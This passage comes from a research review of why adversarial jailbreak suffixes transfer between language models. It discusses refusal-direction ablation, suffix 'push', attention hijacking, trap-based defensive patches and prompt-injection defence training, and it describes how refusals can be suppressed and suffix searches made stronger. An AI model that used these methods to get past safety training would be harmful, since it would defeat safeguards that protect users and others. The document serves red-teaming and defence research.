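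Similar safety training could explain the transfer between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, since the suffix had to overcome much the same trained behaviour in both models. But the two models also come from the same family. Suffixes found on SecAlign-trained Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B, although all of these models had gone through the same kind of defence training. This is strong evidence that shared post-training is not enough for transfer between unrelated models.

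Transfer may still need both a related base model and a related defence. To test this, one could train another copy of Llama-3-8B with a different defence, find an equally strong suffix on it and try that suffix on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Similar transfer would suggest that the model family was responsible, while much weaker transfer would suggest that the shared defence mattered too.

As in other tests of prompt injection, the instruction was harmless. SecAlign teaches the model to reject it because of its position in the input rather than its content. Two models may learn this rule in much the same way, even if their refusals of harmful requests depend on different cues.

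### Adding a small patch to one model

*TrapSuffix* (also titled *Snare*; Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changed only a model's post-training, by adding a small patch. The original and patched models share their pre-training and most of their parameters, so comparing them is closer to a controlled test than comparing models from different developers.

The patch is designed to mislead searches for suffixes. The researchers chose 100 rare strings as traps and trained the model on harmful requests with random suffixes, some of which contained traps. For a request $Q$, a random suffix $S$ and a version $S'$ that contains a trap, one of the training terms is

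$$\max\big(0,\;\mathcal{L}(Q,S')-\mathcal{L}(Q,S)+\gamma\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that GCG tries to minimize and $\gamma$ is a positive margin. The term is zero only if the trap lowers the loss by at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the random suffix has a loss of 2.0, training continues to push until the version with the trap has a loss of 1.6 or less. GCG should then favour the traps. Other terms steer its gradient towards them and train the model to give harmless replies when they appear, without using the usual phrases of refusal.

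Suffixes from the original models had a success rate of zero on the patched copies, but the scoring rule counts an attack as failed if the suffix contains a detectable trap, even when the model gives a harmful answer.

The scoring rule greatly affects the results of new searches run directly on the patched models. The search designed to produce transferable suffixes drew 91 harmful answers, apparently from 300 attempts across the three models. All 91 suffixes contained traps, so the reported success rate is zero. The same search on the original models succeeded about 208 times in 300. The patch therefore seems to have prevented more than half of the harmful answers, and the scoring rule excluded the rest from the count.

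Nothing in the searches on the original models favoured the traps, and Du and colleagues report that the resulting suffixes were not traceable in tests on other models. The failure of these suffixes to transfer from an original model to its patched copy is therefore probably real and not a product of the scoring.

More seriously, the result may not hold for new requests. The harmful requests used to train the patch and the 100 used to test it all came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, so the training and test sets appear to overlap. The patched models may have become harder to attack on those requests in particular.

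If the result holds up, a change in post-training can stop transfer even between two models with identical pre-training, so shared features and common ancestry aren't sufficient for transfer. But ordinary differences in safety training may affect transfer much less than a patch built to interfere with suffixes.

They removed one or two of the patch's four trap-related terms at a time to find out which ones mattered. GCG had succeeded on 4 of 25 requests to the original model, and on none in any version of this test. With so few requests, the test can't show which terms are necessary. The test also didn't include a version with all four terms removed, which would have shown whether the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning also makes old suffixes fail. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts still worked after ordinary fine-tuning of a Llama 3 model, which suggests that old suffixes might too, though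 soft prompts may survive changes that suffixes do not.

The patch also affected transfer from the patched models to other developers' models. The table gives success rates for suffixes found on the original and patched versions of each source model.

| Source | Average on four open models, original → patched (%) | On Yi-1.5-9B, original → patched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 → 14.5 | 25 → 51 |
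| Llama-3-8B | 20.8 → 8.0 | 47 → 11 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0 → 7.8 | 48 → 15 |

The targets did not change, so the differences must come from the suffixes. A source model's post-training can therefore affect transfer by changing which suffixes a search finds, without changing how robust the target is. This makes it harder to explain transfer by the target's safety training alone.

The increase for Qwen is surprising because the patch was meant to make attacks less effective. Success rose only on Yi and, by one point, on Qwen2-14B, and it fell on the other two models. The suffixes from the patched Qwen contained traps, which Yi had never learned to answer harmlessly. The traps may simply have disrupted Yi's refusals. If so, random strings containing the same traps should have a similar effect.

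## Measurements inside the models

A success rate measures how often a suffix overturns refusals, but not what it changes inside the model. With open models, researchers can record the activations while the model processes a request and suffix, before it generates a reply. If a suffix changed two models' activations in corresponding ways, that would explain much of why it works on both.

### The refusal direction

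Most of this research relies on the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the tokens just after each request, which are fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

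$$\mathbf r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between them, (4, 0). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and each combination of layer and marker token gives another candidate for $\mathbf r$. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best with little effect on other behaviour.

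To remove the direction, they subtract each activation's component along it, where $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is $\mathbf r$ scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf a'=\mathbf a-(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\mathbf a)\,\hat{\mathbf r}$$

In the example, this turns (6, 3) into (0, 3). Adding $\mathbf r$ to the activations at one layer turns a harmless request's (1, 3) into (5, 3).

Both changes had the expected effect on all 13 open chat models tested, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

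The 13 models include Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred to neither. A model can therefore have a refusal direction without being vulnerable to other models' suffixes.

A single direction doesn't account for all refusals either. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had Llama 2's usual one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. The directions differed, but adding any of them changed the refusal rate by about the same amount. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the basic method still works on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

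The direction's meaning is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect and acknowledge that it could represent a concept such as harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes later research as finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Arditi and colleagues tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model they studied. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The model's activations aligned closely with the refusal direction both for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level measured on harmless requests. Adding a random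 string is therefore not enough to cause the drop, but the test used only one adversarial suffix and one model.

### Ball and colleagues' regression

Ball and colleagues examined far more suffixes, 10,000 on each of four models: Qwen 2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama 3.2-1B. Their study first appeared in October 2025, and the final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

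They used three measures based on the refusal direction. Let $\mathbf a$ be the activation at the end of a request on its own, and $\mathbf a'$ the activation when a suffix follows the request. Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction:

$$c=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r$$

Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that value:

$$\Delta=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r-\mathbf a'\cdot\mathbf r$$

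Orthogonal shift is the size of the change at right angles to the refusal direction:

$$\delta=\big\lVert(\mathbf a'-\mathbf a)_{\perp}\big\rVert$$

For example, let $\mathbf r$ be (1, 0), and suppose a suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

The researchers tested each suffix on the 99 requests they had not optimized it for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. They used logistic regression to predict success from the three measures and their interactions. The regression gave each request and each suffix its own base rate of success, because some requests are easier to get past a model and some suffixes are stronger.

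Each standardized coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. The last column is the share of the variation in success that the three measures and their interactions explain.

| Suffixes from → tested on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
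| Qwen → Qwen | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69 |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35 |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) | 4 |

Within each model, suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often. Push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. How strongly requests activated the refusal direction also varied most in Vicuna. Ball and colleagues think this could explain why Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix.

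The results for connectivity and push may be largely the same finding. By definition, connectivity minus push is $\mathbf a'\cdot\mathbf r$, the refusal signal that remains after the suffix. This signal increases with connectivity and decreases with push, so both coefficients are consistent with the model simply tending to comply when little of the signal is left.

The evidence on orthogonal shift is weaker. In separate regressions on each measure, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models. When the regression also included push and connectivity, the association became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. A strong suffix tends to change the activation in many directions, so some of the apparent effect of orthogonal shift probably came from push.

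Ball and colleagues also tested whether a suffix works best on requests similar in meaning to the one it was optimized for. Similarity explained at most 0.6% of the variation in success when they measured it with a separate language model built for comparing sentences, and less than 5% when they used the target model's own activations. The particular request and suffix mattered much more.

### One pair of different models

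Only the last two rows of the table concern transfer as defined here, and they cover one pair of models. They use 9,900 suffix-request combinations in each direction, a hundredth of the data for each single model.

For suffixes from Llama 3.2 tested on Qwen, the coefficient for push is 1.34. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1.34}$, or about 3.8. If a suffix had a 5% chance of success, its odds would rise from 0.053 to 0.20, which is a probability of about 17%:

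$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times e^{1.34}\approx0.20,\qquad \frac{0.20}{1+0.20}\approx0.17$$

The 5% is only an illustration. The fitted intercept implies a success rate of about 0.15% for a request and suffix that are average in every respect, and the same increase in push would raise it to about 0.6%.

No measure had a statistically significant effect on transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the suffixes' very low success rate, which left too few successes to analyse, so the result is only weak evidence that push doesn't matter in that direction.

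The regression presumably uses the push each suffix produces on the target, since the coefficients resemble those for Qwen's own suffixes. If so, the significant result shows that a suffix tends to work on Qwen when it suppresses Qwen's refusal direction, which was already true of suffixes found on Qwen. It doesn't explain why a suffix optimized on Llama 3.2 would suppress Qwen's refusal direction.

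The link between how strongly a suffix suppresses the refusal direction and whether it succeeds also partly results from how researchers choose that direction. They select it because removing it makes the model comply, so a suffix that suppresses it should often do the same. The result is still informative, because Ball and colleagues measured the suppression before the model generated a reply, and the suffix could have worked in some other way.

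### Changing the push

Correlation alone can't show that push causes success, so Ball and colleagues also tried to change the measures. In one experiment, they had Vicuna reword each request ten ways. Rewordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly tended to be harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation with the change in success rate was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. In a simple linear model, these correlations would explain about 1% and 3% of the variation.

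In the other experiment, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded push and ran the search on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests. With the best of six weights for the new term, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14%. Rewarding orthogonal shift instead of push raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, but this test used only 2,000 suffix-request pairs, compared with 40,000 for push.

Both gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the best of several weights, and some of the other weights lowered success below the rate for ordinary GCG. The gains are consistent with push having a causal effect, but they are small given that push was the best predictor of success in the regression. These suffixes were optimized and tested on the same model, so the experiment tests universality rather than transfer.

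### Does the same text move both models?

For a suffix to transfer, its text must suppress refusal in both the source and the target, and suppressing refusal must then lead to a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues' experiments on 13 models are good evidence that suppressing refusal does lead to harmful answers. It is harder to explain why the same text suppresses refusal in both models, because they can represent that text with very different numbers.

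Wertheizer and colleagues propose that transfer depends on a direction shared by open models. They cite a correlation between similarity and transfer within model families, but it reversed between families. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) argues that refusal directions in different models correspond to one another, because an intervention derived from one model weakened refusal in another across eight pairs. This result supports a common refusal mechanism, but it doesn't show that a given suffix acts on that mechanism in both models. The correlation that Angell and colleagues found between transfer and similarity on harmless requests has the same limitation, because their similarity measure involves no suffixes.

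A more direct test would give the same suffixes to several models and measure the push on each. If the suffixes with the largest push on one model also had the largest push on another, the models would be responding to some of the same properties of the text. Researchers could then check whether the rankings agree more closely for models with a common ancestor, similar training data or similar safety training. Ball and colleagues' 40,000 suffixes and four models would be enough to start, without searching for new suffixes. The test should include random strings as a baseline.

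### How a suffix displaces the request

Push measures the effect of adding a suffix, but not how the suffix produces it. Arditi and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into a token's activation. They studied the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew mainly on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they drew on the suffix instead and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

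In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect with 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B. The suffixes came from 300 GCG searches, each on a single request, and included some from intermediate steps. The researchers tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

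One experiment took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the marker tokens before the reply from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of the attacks then failed. Stopping the reply itself from attending to the suffix had much less effect. Another experiment paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the attention output at the marker tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

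The suffixes act mainly through a few tokens just before the reply. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes how replies begin, but the suffixes do more than produce an affirmative opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves, blocking attention between the suffix and the tokens just before the reply still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

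They then measured how much of the attention output came from the suffix. At each layer, the attention output at the last marker token is a vector $\mathbf y$, which is the sum of contributions $\mathbf y_i$ from the individual tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf y_i\big)\cdot\mathbf y}{\lVert\mathbf y\rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (6, 1), the request (1, −1) and the other tokens together (1, 0), for a total of (8, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 0.75, the request 0.125 and the other tokens a combined 0.125.

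GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including a historical fact, a style instruction and a handwritten demand for an affirmative opening. In some layers, almost all of the attention output came from the suffix rather than the harmful request.

The handwritten demand asked clearly for an affirmative opening but had less dominance than the optimized suffixes, which is further evidence that a suffix is more than a garbled version of that request. A readable message could still contribute, and the paper's example suffix includes legible words about agreeing.

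### Dominance and universality

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma2, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the layer using 10 requests and found similar values on 20 others, so the choice probably didn't inflate the result much. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the correlation was 0.62. The relationship also held among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance is not merely a by-product of success. But some of the suffixes came from different steps of the same search, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent suffixes would.

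Dominance is a plausible explanation for universality. If a suffix largely displaces the request in the activations that lead to a refusal, the subject of the request matters less. This would also explain why similarity of meaning predicted so little in Ball and colleagues' data.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the causal role of dominance by both raising and lowering it. When they rewarded attention to the suffix during the search, the average suffix worked on more requests.

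| Model | Ordinary GCG: requests answered (%) | With attention to the suffix rewarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 |

They also weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the marker tokens. On test sets chosen so that 60% of the attacks initially succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary benchmarks dropped by at most about two percentage points. This is stronger causal evidence than Ball and colleagues' altered search provides, and it comes from three model families.

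These experiments each examine one model at a time, and Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test whether suffixes with high dominance on one model also worked on another. How much attention a token receives depends on parameters that each model learns separately, so a string could dominate in Gemma2 and have little effect in Qwen. Model families also use different marker tokens before the reply, so a suffix that transfers through dominance has to affect markers that may not have been part of the search.

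### Comparing a suffix on its source and target

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, compared the same suffix on two models. They added a short phrase that prompted the model to describe the input's intent, then measured how much the model's prediction changed when they removed parts of the input. They call a part's share of the total effect its perceived importance.

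Lin and colleagues' main example is a five-word request to build a bomb, with a suffix optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On that model, the two most harmful words accounted for 58% of the importance without the suffix. With the suffix added, it accounted for 63% and each word of the request for 7% or 8%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix accounted for only 35% and each word of the request for between 12% and 14%, and the model refused. They conclude that the suffix obscured the request's intent on the source model but not on the target.

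They argue that this happens because the search fits the suffix to the source model's parameters, using combinations of tokens that don't have the same effect on other models. To illustrate this, they swapped the two halves of the suffix, and its importance on the source model fell from 63% to 40%. Their explanation is also consistent with the decline in transfer late in the 2023 search and with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that the prompts that transferred best were less sensitive to word order.

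However, the swap test uses only the source model, and ordinary sentences also depend on word order. The test shows that the suffix depends on the order of its tokens, but not that this order works on only one model.

Perceived importance also doesn't match transfer well in the paper's examples. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with PAIR, a method in which a language model writes persuasive text around a request in ordinary English. This text's share of importance fell from 67% on the source model to 43% on the target, a drop of 24 percentage points, compared with 28 for the GCG suffix. Although the drops were similar, the reported success rate on that target was 56% for PAIR and 1.4% for GCG. Across all of AdvBench, the two models' importance scores differed about 40% more for GCG than for PAIR, which fits the researchers' account better than the single example does.

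The table gives results for GCG suffixes that Lin and colleagues optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rates come from the keyword judge, and GPT-3.5 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Target | ASR on AdvBench (%) | ASR on MaliciousInstruct (%) | Average harmfulness on AdvBench (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 3 | 1.05 |
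| Vicuna-13B | 92.3 | 96 | 3.23 |
| Mixtral | 96.1 | 95 | 3.24 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2 | 87 | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3 | 72 | 1.53 |

The suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on its closest relative, Llama-2-13B-Chat, but seemed to work almost every time on models from other developers, such as Vicuna and Mixtral. Overfitting to the source model's parameters can't explain this pattern by itself, because the suffixes should then have failed on Vicuna and Mixtral too. The target models must also have differed in how vulnerable they were to attack.

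The high success rates are less certain than they look, because there is no baseline without a suffix and the keyword judge can count harmless replies as successes. On OpenAI's o1-preview, the success rate was 43.3%, but the average harmfulness score was 1.53 out of 5. If every refusal scored 1, the replies counted as successes averaged about 2.2. The judge is less likely to explain the low success rates on the two Llama models, because their harmfulness scores were also low.

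Lin and colleagues' explanation also depends on the claim that a successful suffix stops the source model from recognizing a harmful request. Research summarized in *Minionese* suggests that a model can still represent the harm while its refusal is suppressed. Perceived importance can't distinguish these cases because it measures which words affect a prediction, not whether the model represents the request as harmful. Measuring separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the source and target models could show whether a suffix that fails to transfer leaves the target model's recognition of harm, its refusal, or both intact.

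### Where triggers lie in embedding space

In an earlier study, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) looked in GPT-2's activations for the meaning of a machine-made trigger, found by Wallace and colleagues, that makes the model produce racist text. They proposed that the trigger acts as a rough summary of the text it was optimized to produce, so GPT-2 continues from it much as it would from a meaningful racist sentence.

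To test this, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer activations over the tokens of the trigger and of each sentence in several groups, then compressed these 768-number averages with a dimensionality-reduction method. The trigger lay close to the racist text used in the search and to other racist text, and further from positive sentences about racial groups and sentences on unrelated topics. Its position remained similar across a range of compression settings.

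Triggers for two other topics, flat-Earth claims and opposition to vaccines, gave less specific results. They lay close to the text they were optimized to produce but also to sentences arguing the opposite, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccines or a round Earth. The triggers seem to have captured the topic better than the opinion about it.

Ordinary words may account for much of this. The racist trigger ends with a word for a racial group, and the other two contain words about their topics. Of the 24 possible orders of the first trigger's words, only six produced coherent racist text, and the group word came last in five of those. When Subhash and colleagues replaced that word with 100 random English words, only five of the resulting triggers produced problematic text. Random garbled strings containing the same topical words would have been a useful control. If these also lay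 close to the target text, the search would have contributed little beyond the meaning of those words.

Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the activations may give an incomplete picture. GPT-2 has no safety training, so none of this shows how a string overcomes a refusal. The same trigger also made Meta's OPT-350M produce racist text without a new search. If the trigger works through its approximate meaning, it should affect any model that has learned similar associations from web text, but the researchers did not measure where the trigger lies in OPT's activations. They describe transfer as an open problem.
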